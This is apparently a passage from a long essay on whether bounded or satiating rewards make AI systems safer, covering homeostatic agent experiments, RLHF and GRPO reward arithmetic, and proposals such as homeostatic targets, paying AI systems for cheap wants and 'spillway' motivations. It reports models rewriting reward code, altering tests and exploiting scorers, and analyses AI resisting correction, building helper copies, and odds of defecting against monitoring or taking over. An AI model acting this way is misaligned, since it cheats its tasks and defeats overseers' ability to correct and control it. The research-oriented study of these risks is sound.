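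Some independent evidence supports the idea that language models have poor control over long tasks. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine business, and every model failed in some runs. Models forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered, whether or not they had run out of room for the conversation. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a model's ability to stay on course and recover from errors depends on the software around it, which controls what information it receives at each step. In BioBlue, that software did little except pass along an ever longer history.

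But a general loss of control should have affected both variables. In the trial that ended 11,000 units too high, the first variable had fallen 6 units below its target just before the final step. The model added exactly 6 units to it and nothing to the other. So it was still reading the current levels and responding correctly to one of them. The models also managed a single target for the same 100 steps, which suggests that the number of steps alone did not cause the failure.

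Copying can itself be a form of poor control. The models didn't need the history, because the current levels were enough to choose a good answer. Researchers could test a possible fix by repeating the two-target task and showing the model only the current state. If the runaway increases disappeared, that would be strong evidence for copying. If they continued, a learned bias would become more plausible. Pihlakas and Kuriakose mention work by Meyerson and colleagues that recommends removing raw histories to improve performance, but they point out that a model without a history can't learn from its experience during the task.

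*BioBlue* also suggests that long repetition may push a model's internal activity into a state resembling stress or boredom, though it advises caution about such terms. This idea can't be tested with the answers in the logs. The abstract of a later version favours copying as the explanation, but leaves open why copying causes these failures only when the model has several objectives. An answer with two numbers may give the model more patterns to continue, and may let it manage one number while continuing an earlier pattern in the other.

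The BioBlue trials are poor evidence of how often current models would fail, because companies have released much stronger models since 2024. Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes models' growing success at long tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, both of which the BioBlue models lacked. Models still lose sight of the overall goal at times, however, and *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate agent to watch them at work and steer them back when they do.

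### What an agent could do in a larger world

These agents had little chance to accumulate anything. The grid agent could walk and consume, the simulated animal could walk and eat, and the language models could type a number. None could store food, take control of its source or persuade anyone to help. As with the birds in the water experiment, we can therefore learn little from them about what a satisfied agent would do with more options.

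The grid experiment does not test the argument that a satisfied agent still has reason to protect its supplies, because food never runs out and nobody can take it away. Even if someone could, the agent's discount factor of 0.5 makes a loss ten steps later count about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so most threats to its future would barely affect its choices.

A larger grid could test this much as a water tank that animals could fill for later would. Researchers could let the agent carry resources to a store, make the corners run dry at unpredictable times, and vary the discount factor, which they can't do with an animal. If the argument about security is right, patient agents in unreliable worlds should build up large stores while keeping their internal variables at 5. Adding a second agent that could raid the store would make the test more informative, because the first agent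 could respond by guarding it, sharing, or seizing all four corners. Pihlakas's worlds already have some of these features, including food that can run out and a second agent that needs it.

Failures in a small world are easier to interpret than successes. If a model can't hold two visible numbers near their targets, nobody should trust it to regulate something more complicated without help. But the runaway trials don't show that a model would seek resources, because asking for 325 units took no more effort than asking for none, and the model met no obstacle. Researchers could test for this by making the model find a new way to get each batch, perhaps by solving a different puzzle or bargaining with a different supplier. If the model was only counting upwards in fives, it would probably fail at the first obstacle, whereas a model that was seeking the resource would look for a way around it.

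## How reward works in the training of current AI models

A training reward, unlike the points in the BioBlue tasks, changes the network itself, making some answers more likely and others less likely. The safety argument is based on the assumption that this reward is a single number with no upper limit. That is roughly true of basic training on human preferences, but training on tasks with checkable answers caps each reward. Developers now often use both kinds of training.

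### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a model that can already write reasonable answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people prefer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_0))}}$$

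An answer that scores 2 points more than another should win 88% of comparisons. A lead of 4.6 points corresponds to 99%, and a lead of 6.9 points to 99.9%. The probability never reaches 100%, so there is no highest possible score, just as there was none for the robot that earned a point per can.

The model then answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximizes

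$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{drift}$$

Drift here is the KL divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old model's. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the known result that the best possible trade-off between reward and drift comes from multiplying each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, a 2-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 7.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 485 million.

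The drift penalty therefore resembles the effort of pursuing a reward more than it resembles satiation. It limits how far the model moves but doesn't make further points less valuable, so a large enough score can outweigh it. If a flaw in the reward model gives some strange answer 50 extra points, training will make that answer enormously more likely even with $\beta = 1$. Some developers leave the penalty out, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does in its reinforcement learning runs.

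Such flaws matter because the score only approximates what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the problem using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on its judgments and optimized answers against that second model. Beyond a certain point, more optimization made the answers worse by the gold standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical pattern, in which the learned score may keep climbing while true preference levels off or falls.

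### Training on tasks with checkable answers

A program can often check whether the answer to a mathematics or programming problem is right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on such problems keeps most of the earlier method but replaces the reward model with this check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model this way, with rules that scored accuracy and format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model because a model in large-scale training may learn to exploit the reward model.

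A pass earns 1 point and a failure earns 0, so the reward for each answer is capped, but the total still rises with the success rate. Over 10,000 problems, a model that succeeds 99% of the time earns 9,900 points, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time earns 9,990. The second model still scores higher, just as the agent that wanted a red car always had reason to check once more.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model can end the improvement earlier. If a pass earns 1 point and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the starting odds of a pass by $e^{1/\beta}$. A model that starts with even odds would end up passing 99.3% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$, and 99.995% with $\beta = 0.1$.

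Much current training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times and the algorithm compares each reward $r$ with the rest of the group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

The advantage, $A$, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer. If four of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets about +0.94 and each failing answer gets about −0.94. If seven pass, the one failing answer gets −2.47 and each passing answer gets +0.35. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the question no longer changes the model.

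This resembles satiation, but it comes late. A model that succeeds 99% of the time still fails at least once in about 8% of groups of eight, and a lone failure gets −2.47. At 99.9%, such groups are about a tenth as common, but the correction in each is just as strong.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the push towards right answers weaken more slowly as the success rate nears 100%. For a model that only chooses between a right and a wrong answer, the average push towards the right one is proportional to $p(1-p)$ without the division, where $p$ is the success rate, and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it, if groups are large. When the success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, the push weakens about tenfold without the division and about threefold with it. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a slight difference in the same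 direction in its comparison of training methods.

### How several graders become one number

Training a recent model can involve many rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists with GRPO, each on reward signals for its own domain. Rules or test cases score easy-to-check tasks. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model with the model being trained, which judges answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. Reinforcement learning improves its judging too. More than ten specialists then teach a single student model, which learns to match their probabilities on text it writes itself. This last stage has no reward for good answers, and it replaced an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning.

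Within a single reinforcement learning run, each answer usually ends up with one number. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), which trains a model to search for information, adds up four rewards with weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.15 for format, 0.05 for length and up to 0.3 for tool use. In a weighted sum like this, strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. *V-Rubrics* (2026) also adds up yes-or-no criteria with weights that sum to 1, but lets one confirmed violation cancel the credit, however well the answer does on the other criteria.

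Most of these rewards are capped, and a few penalize excess. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, an answer longer than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) loses more the longer it gets, up to 0.5 points. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to a peaked reward. According to the paper, penalizing only overspending of a reasoning budget would encourage a system to give up early on hard questions, so it penalizes wrong answers both for exceeding the budget and for leaving much of it unused. It penalizes correct answers only for exceeding the budget.

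Adding rewards together can also distort them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO assigns the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, to a pair of answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 as to a pair with 0 and 2, although the better answer in the second pair met two goals instead of one. The same arithmetic also enlarges very small differences, which creates a problem for satiation.

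| Two answers to one question | Rewards | Advantages without the division | Advantages with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fails, one passes | 0 and 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| Both pass, one gets a small style bonus | 1 and 1.001 | ±0.0005 | ±0.71 |
| Both are close to a ceiling of 1 | 0.990 and 0.999 | ±0.0045 | ±0.71 |
| Both pass | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

Once both answers are correct, a style bonus of a thousandth of a point influences training as much as correctness did before. The agent with two goods behaved similarly, because its weak want for $y$ became the stronger one after its want for $x$ was nearly satisfied. Here, though, the change happens on a single question, and other questions in the same round of training may still reward correctness.

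Liu and colleagues propose normalizing each reward separately before adding them, which gives advantages of ±1.41 to the pair with 0 and 2. In their experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming, this worked better than GRPO. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another. However, separate normalization fails on one of their own examples, in which two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. They expect the method to distinguish these answers, but by their formula the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they add up to zero for every answer.

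They also found that a model often concentrates on whichever reward is easiest to get, almost regardless of how the rewards are weighted. Making the easy reward available only after the model does well enough on the hard one worked better than changing the weighting. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training AI caregivers, lists as a limitation that the method treats safety as just one of five rewards.

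### Experiments with rewards that saturate

If satiation restrains exploitation, a reward that flattens out as the score rises should keep a model from chasing flaws in the reward model. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the raw score with

$$u(y) = \ln \sigma\left(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer that is good enough. Well below the reference, each extra point of score adds almost a full point of reward. Above it, each extra point soon adds almost nothing, and the reward never exceeds zero.

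Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and a second answer 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training on the raw score multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by about 10. Training on the saturating reward multiplies it by only 1.01.

Saturation also changes how two rewards add up. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same total. The transformed rewards favour the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8, because further success on harmlessness can't make up for poor helpfulness. The homeostatic agent that was both hungry and thirsty switched to water for much the same reason.

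Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Larger models, which had no part in the training, judged the results. The saturating reward did better than the raw score at every level of drift. It produced fewer answers with very high or very low scores. Models trained on it also relied less on shortcuts that the reward models favoured, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

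The position of the reference was crucial. When every request had the same fixed reference, the saturating reward did worse than the raw score. If the reference is too low, the reward flattens before the model has learned enough, and if it is too high, the reward stays effectively linear. The second case resembles the homeostatic agent that started 1,000 units short of its set point.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues set explicit targets for rewards. They used two rewards to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a real reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers first found how high each reward could go before text quality, judged by other automatic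 measures, began to fall. They then used these points as targets and adjusted the weight on each reward during training according to whether that reward was above or below its target.

Two methods did best. One required both rewards to reach at least their targets, and the other required them to match the targets. Both otherwise kept the model as close as possible to its starting version. Setting the targets 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered the final quality, and setting them 10% too high also made the results worse. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a reward equal to minus the squared distance from each target, which is close to a homeostatic drive. It did worse than the two best methods, perhaps because its weights were fixed.

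These targets apply to the model's average reward, not to each answer, so a model could meet them by mixing excessive and inadequate answers, much as Armstrong's satisficer could meet its target with a gamble. The method also needs an independent measure of quality to determine where the targets should be.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their own method uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, which lies between 0 and 1, rises fastest near the reference and then levels off. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples with PPO, an algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts future reward. Another language model then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, with a correction for length.

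| Reward used in training | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Raw score, clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Raw score, rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, as in Fu and colleagues | 70.8% |

The clipped reward failed completely, even though it has an upper limit at any given moment. A likely reason is that this limit rises with the running average of the model's scores, much as the set point rose in rats that had access to cocaine for six hours a day. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the rescaled reward's limits also move and it did well. Fixed limits also helped, and lower ones helped more.

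The log-sigmoid did much better in experiments by Wang and colleagues, who invented it. They tried many strengths of drift penalty, while Fu and colleagues used a single weak one in this comparison, so the two results may not conflict. The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit, which could make rewards harder for the critic to predict.

The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% overstates the sigmoid's benefit because it compares models after a fixed amount of training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improved the best model from any point in training. It mostly gave developers more time to stop training before quality collapsed. One of the four models they tested, Qwen3-4B, showed no evident collapse even when trained on the raw score.

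The effect was also smaller with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's critic, which very large rewards can destabilize and which GRPO doesn't have. Group normalization may also help explain the difference. With two answers per group, any transformation that preserves the order of their rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, as the table of advantages shows for two answers near a ceiling. Fu and colleagues used groups of five, in which saturation can change the relative spacing of the rewards, but normalization still removes their overall scale. Developers who want a reward to satiate therefore have to check that the learning algorithm doesn't undo the satiation.

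The experiments are good evidence that a well-placed limit can reduce exploitation of a flawed reward model. But they used fairly small models, mostly tested single replies in conversation, and gave no model a chance to gather resources. A limit also doesn't repair the flaw. If a wrong answer can fool the grader, the model may still learn to give it, though the limit leaves little extra reward for fooling the grader more thoroughly. Adding reward terms can also create new flaws, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model could exploit each term.

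### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that maximizing a reward could be enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is to minimize hunger. To do this well, it has to recognize nuts, plan where to store them, remember where they are and keep other squirrels from stealing them. Hunger satiates, so their hypothesis doesn't require an unlimited reward. But the example also supports the argument about security, because a drive that a few nuts can satisfy still leads the squirrel to hide a store of food and deceive other squirrels.

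Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number can't account for some aspects of biological or artificial intelligence, and that systems should represent several objectives explicitly. They added that even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be unacceptable.

In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) take a position between these two. They think one number works when the objectives are measurable, stable, comparable and legitimately open to trade-offs, as in code that has to pass tests. They think one number fails when some requirements should not be traded off. For example, an answer that reveals someone's private data should not become acceptable because it is helpful. The system then first has to work out which objectives apply and which of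 them are constraints.

This objection is convincing against a plain weighted sum but weaker against single rewards in general. In Wang and colleagues' method, an answer with only a 0.1% chance of being harmless enough gets about −6.9 for harmlessness. Raising its chance of being helpful enough from 50% to 100% adds only 0.7, so helpfulness can't compensate. The total is still one number, but a very low harmlessness score works almost like a veto, provided the graders recognize the harm.

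Writing a requirement as a constraint may also change less than it seems to. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with a reward $R$ and a cost $C$ that should stay below a limit $d$. With a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$, training maximizes the average of

$$R - \lambda(C-d) = (R - \lambda C) + \lambda d$$

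The last term is constant, so the limit doesn't affect what the model learns. The constraint works as a limit only if $\lambda$ changes depending on whether the model meets the constraint, as the weights did in Moskovitz and colleagues' experiment.

Vamplew and colleagues make a good case for keeping objectives separate, since developers can then see which objectives a model is neglecting and change its priorities. But, as with the can robot, adding objectives doesn't make any of them satiate.

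### What a trained model wants

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained system need not pursue what its training rewarded. When an action earns a reward, the algorithm strengthens whatever processes in the network led to that action, and those processes may not represent reward at all. Even an agent that understands its own reward system doesn't have to aim for as much reward as possible. People, for example, can avoid an addictive drug because they know how rewarding it would be.

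A model that earns a point whenever its program passes some tests might come to care about working programs, passing tests, pleasing the user or the point itself. Or it might just acquire good programming habits. If the tests are sound, all of these earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one the model learns.

A cap on reward during training doesn't automatically cap the model's goals. A model whose goal is working programs may treat each program as finished once it works, but still try to produce as many working programs as possible. Training capped the reward for each problem and never let the model choose the number of problems. Conversely, training on a raw preference score, which has no ceiling, could produce a model that only has a habit of writing clear and polite answers.

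Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a model's goal, but it does not rule this out. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested how far reward exploitation can spread. They trained a language model in a series of situations that it could exploit, beginning with flattery of the user's political views. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which they had never trained it to change. The model rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also altered tests that might have revealed the change. A model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. The behaviour was rare even after training that encouraged exploitation, but habit alone does not easily explain it, because the exact action was new.

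In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organization METR found exploitation in more ordinary tests. OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one case, it found the scoring program's precomputed answer and returned that instead of doing the work. When METR asked it afterwards whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no in all ten trials. This is strong evidence that the model could pursue a score at the expense of the task. It doesn't settle whether the model wanted reward itself, because a learned drive to pass whatever test it is given would lead to the same behaviour.

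A model whose only goal is to pass the current test can be satiated and stop once it passes, but a model whose goal is reward over its whole future has reason to protect the process that provides it, even if each reward is capped at 1.

Some people who work on AI safety also expect very capable agents to be ruthless by default, caring about people only as means to an end. They think concern for others depends on special features of human motivation, which developers would have to build into AI deliberately. Others respond that most people aren't ruthless and that models trained on human writing often behave considerately. Pessimists reply that powerful people have often been ruthless when they could get away with it, and that laws would do little to restrain a system clever enough to evade them.

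Capping a reward does not resolve this disagreement, because a cap does not give an agent the kind of scruple that stops Thorstad's would-be bank robber. A ruthless agent with modest wants could still harm anyone who threatened to keep it from satisfying those wants.

So whether a reward is bounded doesn't reliably determine whether the wants it produces are bounded. For example, if the can-collecting robot trains only in offices with fewer than 20 cans a day, the open-ended and bounded scoring rules give it exactly the same rewards. Training will therefore produce the same robot under both rules, and the cap won't affect what it does when it first enters an office with 40 cans. The shape of the reward can make a difference only if training includes days when the robot could collect too many cans, and the robot will learn to stop only if stopping earns more reward than carrying on.

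## Proposals to give AI systems wants that can be satisfied

Because a cap on training reward doesn't reliably cap what a model wants, some researchers propose working on the wants themselves. Roland Pihlakas, who built the grid worlds with food, drink and gold, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025) that an AI should have several targets and lose points for going over them as well as for falling short. The suggested reward is

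$$\text{reward} = -\sum_i w_i\,(\text{target}_i - \text{actual}_i)^2$$

where the weight $w_i$ sets how much each objective matters. Safety goes into the same sum, for example as a target of zero people harmed. Pihlakas expects an agent with this reward to balance its aims, rest when it has met them, and accept correction.

### Balancing several targets

Squaring the deviations penalizes one large deviation more than several small ones with the same total. Suppose an agent is 10 units short of each of two equally weighted targets and can make up 10 units in total. If it puts all 10 toward one target, the remaining penalty is 100. If it splits them evenly, the penalty is 50. If the penalty were equal to the total shortage, it would be 10 either way, and the agent would have no reason to balance the two targets.

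The formula resembles Keramati and Gutkin's drive without the root, so severe thirst no longer weakens the penalty for overeating.

Pihlakas reports using such penalties in workforce-planning software for 15 years. This is some evidence that the penalties balance competing aims in practice, though software that plans staff time has little opportunity to hoard resources or resist correction.

Pihlakas concedes that balancing needs can go wrong. An agent that always served its largest shortage would run back and forth between food and water and get too little of both. A target it can't reach might also take all its attention, because that target would always be the furthest from being met. When the penalty is the square of the shortfall, very slow progress is more dangerous than none. Suppose an agent is 1,000 units short of one target and 10 units short of another. An hour's work that brings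 it 0.01 units closer to the first lowers the penalty by about 20, while an hour that brings it a whole unit closer to the second lowers it by only 19. If the agent knew that it could make no progress on the distant target, it would ignore it and work on the others.

An agent may also fail to learn the balanced behaviour that its reward favours. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. These needs grew at every step, and relieving them brought reward. When the needs grew slowly, no agent got stuck in a loop. When a need took 30 steps to grow from zero to its maximum, 18 of 20 agents ended up repeating the same rewarded actions, such as dropping the key and picking it up again. When the needs grew even faster, these agents kept the need to pick things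 up low while the other two stayed at or near their maximum, although squaring should have made those two more urgent. The looping did not last in a second task, and it disappeared when Metoyer turned off a step that rescales the learning signal, so recurring needs do not always cause it.

### Resting when the targets are met

Pihlakas expects an agent that has met its targets to stay idle. If someone asks it for 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and stops looking for improvements. Pihlakas acknowledges that many needs return, as a person's need for novelty does each day, and that money and protection against future risks have no natural limit. For these open-ended aims, Pihlakas suggests diminishing returns, which would slow the agent but stop it only if acquiring more also took some effort.

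Squaring the distance from the target gives the agent another reason to keep working. If its target is 100 paperclips in a bin, the penalty is 100 points for losing 10 of them and 10,000 for losing all of them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything is therefore slightly worse for the agent than being three paperclips short for certain. Because large losses are penalized so steeply, the agent has a strong incentive to insure against disasters as well as to balance its aims.

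One commenter on Pihlakas's post objects, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that a lazy AI could create a helper that isn't lazy. To protect its 100 paperclips, it could have a tireless copy of itself build a fortress around the bin. Other needs wouldn't prevent this, because the AI could meet them while its copy worked. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that even real laziness would not last in an AI capable enough to develop miracle cures.

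Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, and calls homeostasis necessary for safety but not sufficient. Pihlakas also argues that making the copy has drawbacks for the first AI, because it remains accountable for the copy and the fortress might damage other things it has targets for. Pihlakas adds that whoever ordered the paperclips will probably take them away, so the AI has no need to keep 100 in the bin.

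The point about the order is the best of these replies, but it changes the goal. The agent no longer has to maintain a level of 100 by making more whenever someone takes some, so once it has filled the order, it has nothing left to defend. The other two replies work only if people can hold the AI accountable and its designers thought to include whatever the fortress would damage.

An agent can also reach its targets without doing its job, by changing its needs directly. Metoyer gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 agents with this action learned to reach the goal, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The other 78 failed even though the best plan, pressing the reset once or twice and still reaching the goal, earned more reward. That plan earned at least 1.46 points on every layout Metoyer checked, while relieving the needs could earn at most $3 \times 0.5^2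 = 0.75$ points, because each need started at 0.5.

The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and when needs grew slowly, they pressed the reset less often than chance, so it would be misleading to say they became hooked on it. Metoyer interprets this as a failure to learn the task. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 points per press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3.

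The satisfied agents did nothing extreme, but they also did little useful work, which would give developers a reason to make the agents' needs harder to satisfy. The agents in Metoyer's experiment also faced no penalty for overshooting their needs, so the experiment tests a simpler design than the one Pihlakas proposes. Pihlakas's experiments measured whether existing systems can keep to such targets, but not whether an agent built around those targets would rest or accept correction.

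### Accepting correction

Pihlakas argues that a homeostatic agent has little reason to make long plans, because its design assumes that its targets may change. Once it is in balance, it also has no strong reason to oppose a new task. This argument works better for small corrections than for large ones. If operators wanted to raise the target from 100 paperclips to 200, the outcome would be 100 paperclips too many by the agent's present target, a squared penalty of 10,000 points. The agent would have good reason to prevent the change if it could do so with little effort. For a change from 100 to 101, the penalty would be only 1 point.

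Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that most goals give an AI a reason to avoid updates, because it usually achieves a goal better by continuing to pursue it.

A designer could instead have the agent score future outcomes by whatever target it has at that point. It would then have no objection to a target of 200. But an agent with an empty bin could get a perfect score by persuading its operators to set the target to zero. Pihlakas wants agents that neither resist changes to their targets nor try to cause them, and says the details still need to be worked out and tested.

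In Hudson's solution, the agent judges each action by the reward it would expect if it could block updates at no cost, so it gains nothing by spending effort to block them. A later version of *Corrigibility Transformation* reports that this made agents accept correction in grid worlds and that it also worked on language models as part of their instructions. The method applies to nearly any goal, so the agent accepts correction because of Hudson's addition rather than a set point.

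Pihlakas would also give the agent an objective to be agreeable. That might help, but an open-ended maximizer could have the same objective, and if the agent's objectives were combined in a weighted sum, a large enough penalty on another objective would outweigh it.

### Satisfying wants that are cheap to meet

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes satisfying some wants that training may already have produced by accident. For example, an AI might want a high score from whatever grades its work. Developers would give the AI such things when doing so takes few resources, as long as nobody catches it undermining their control.

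The argument relies on an analogy with hunger. A good person can be hungry, but almost anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat, so stable societies try to give people honest ways to get food. Hunger can also make a dog work harder for treats, but only while the trainer can see what it does and controls the food. Much of the safety research that developers want from AI is hard to check, so an AI doing that research would be more like a dog the trainer can't see.

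Developers can easily give an AI a high score because they can do so without changing the model they deploy. If the AI wanted a real training update, they could even compute one and then discard it. Redwood Research estimates that computing an update for every output would add about 70% to the cost of running the model.

Developers set the payment by offering the AI a choice on real tasks. It can have a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, or a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a neutral outcome otherwise. They adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. If the best cheap outcome is worth 1 to the AI and the neutral outcome 0, the payment is then worth about 0.99. If the AI always prefers the gamble, the developers can instead pay it with a lottery that gives at least a 99% chance of the best cheap outcome.

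Now suppose the AI considers defecting, with a probability $p$ of success. If it has only cheap wants, success is worth at most 1. If it fails and the developers catch it, it gets 0. Let $c$ be its confidence that they will pay as promised. It should defect only if

$$p > 0.99\,c$$

An AI that fully trusts its developers would defect only if its chance of success were above 99%, while one that gets only 0.3 from cooperating would defect at just above 30%. If the first AI thought the developers were only 50% likely to pay, a 50% chance of success would be enough. It has some reason to doubt them, because developers can influence what it believes, including its memory of past payments.

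The condition also assumes that developers catch every failed attempt. If 99% of failures go unnoticed and the AI still gets paid, a 50% chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile. If all failures go unnoticed, the AI has nothing to lose by trying. Paying the AI therefore works only alongside good monitoring, and Redwood Research regards the two as complementary.

Meeting an AI's easily satisfied wants can make it more dangerous if it also has ambitious ones. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious. Once developers satisfy the 90%, the ambitious 10% almost completely determines what the AI does, although the AI would still lose what developers give it if it were caught. Similarly, people who oppose a government have more time to organize a rebellion once they have enough to eat. If success were worth 10 to the AI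 instead of 1, a 10% chance of success would be enough to make rebelling worthwhile, even if the AI fully trusted the developers. Developers would therefore need good evidence that nearly all of the AI's unintended wants are easily satisfied, which is harder to get than evidence that some of them are.

A satisfied AI might also stop trying, for example by giving up on a program that has failed its tests ten times. Developers could train it to work hard while satisfied, but the training might make it care so much about success that what they give it no longer satisfies it. Redwood Research calls this "hedonic adaptation", and it resembles the rising set point in rats with long daily access to cocaine. Developers could measure the AI's preferences again and adjust what they give it, but that would not help if nothing they could easily provide satisfied it any more.

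Redwood Research does not expect satiation to work on systems far more powerful than people, because their chance of taking over could be well above 99%. It recommends the method mainly for earlier systems that can't take over but whose desire for a good score makes their safety research unreliable. A weaker AI could still defect if it overestimated its chance of success.

Redwood Research has so far tried offering this choice only informally, in two conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model could have $50 donated to charity or take a 90% chance of getting something cheap that it wanted more. It denied having any such wants in both conversations, but picked the donation in one and declined to choose in the other. We can't tell from two conversations whether the model has no wants that are cheap to satisfy or just doesn't report them.

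### Training in a want for a high score

In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Redwood Research proposes training a model to want a high score on its current task. A spillway is a channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. If flawed rewards teach the model to cheat, the aim is for it to cheat for the score rather than out of habit, because satisfying a model's wants will not stop a habit. Developers can later remove the motive to cheat for the score by promising the model full marks whatever it does.

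*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) describes a first test with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers taught the model about a fictional AI whose desire for a score works like hunger, then trained it on 200 examples in which this AI is unsatisfied and decides to cheat. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming problems that each had one faulty test, so that correct programs failed and only cheating earned the reward. When given new problems and told that its desire for a score was satisfied, the model cheated about 10% of the time. When trained without the 200 examples, it cheated about 100% of the time.

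They compared this with inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to cheat during training so that it doesn't learn to cheat unasked. Cheating afterwards was about 50% with a general request and about 0% with a request that specified the method. However, the comparison is uneven because these models had none of the preparatory training.

The 10% result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the model has a want that satiates, because the model may have learned a rule to cheat only when the prompt describes it as unsatisfied. One of the researchers' published training examples includes this rule, with a fictional AI reasoning that it would write a correct program if it were satisfied. The unsatisfied model also cheated on simple problems with sound tests, where an honest program would have earned full marks. Researchers could learn more by varying the promised score. A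 model that really wants a high score should cheat more when guaranteed half marks than when guaranteed full marks.

### A drive to persist

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, also begin with homeostasis, but they give their agent a drive that never satiates. The world can damage the agent's body, and the agent will die unless it keeps acting to prevent this. It has to keep its internal variables within bounds to stay alive, and surviving for as long as possible in an unpredictable world also requires it to be ready for almost anything. They therefore argue that the agent should maximize its empowerment, its capacity to influence what happens next.

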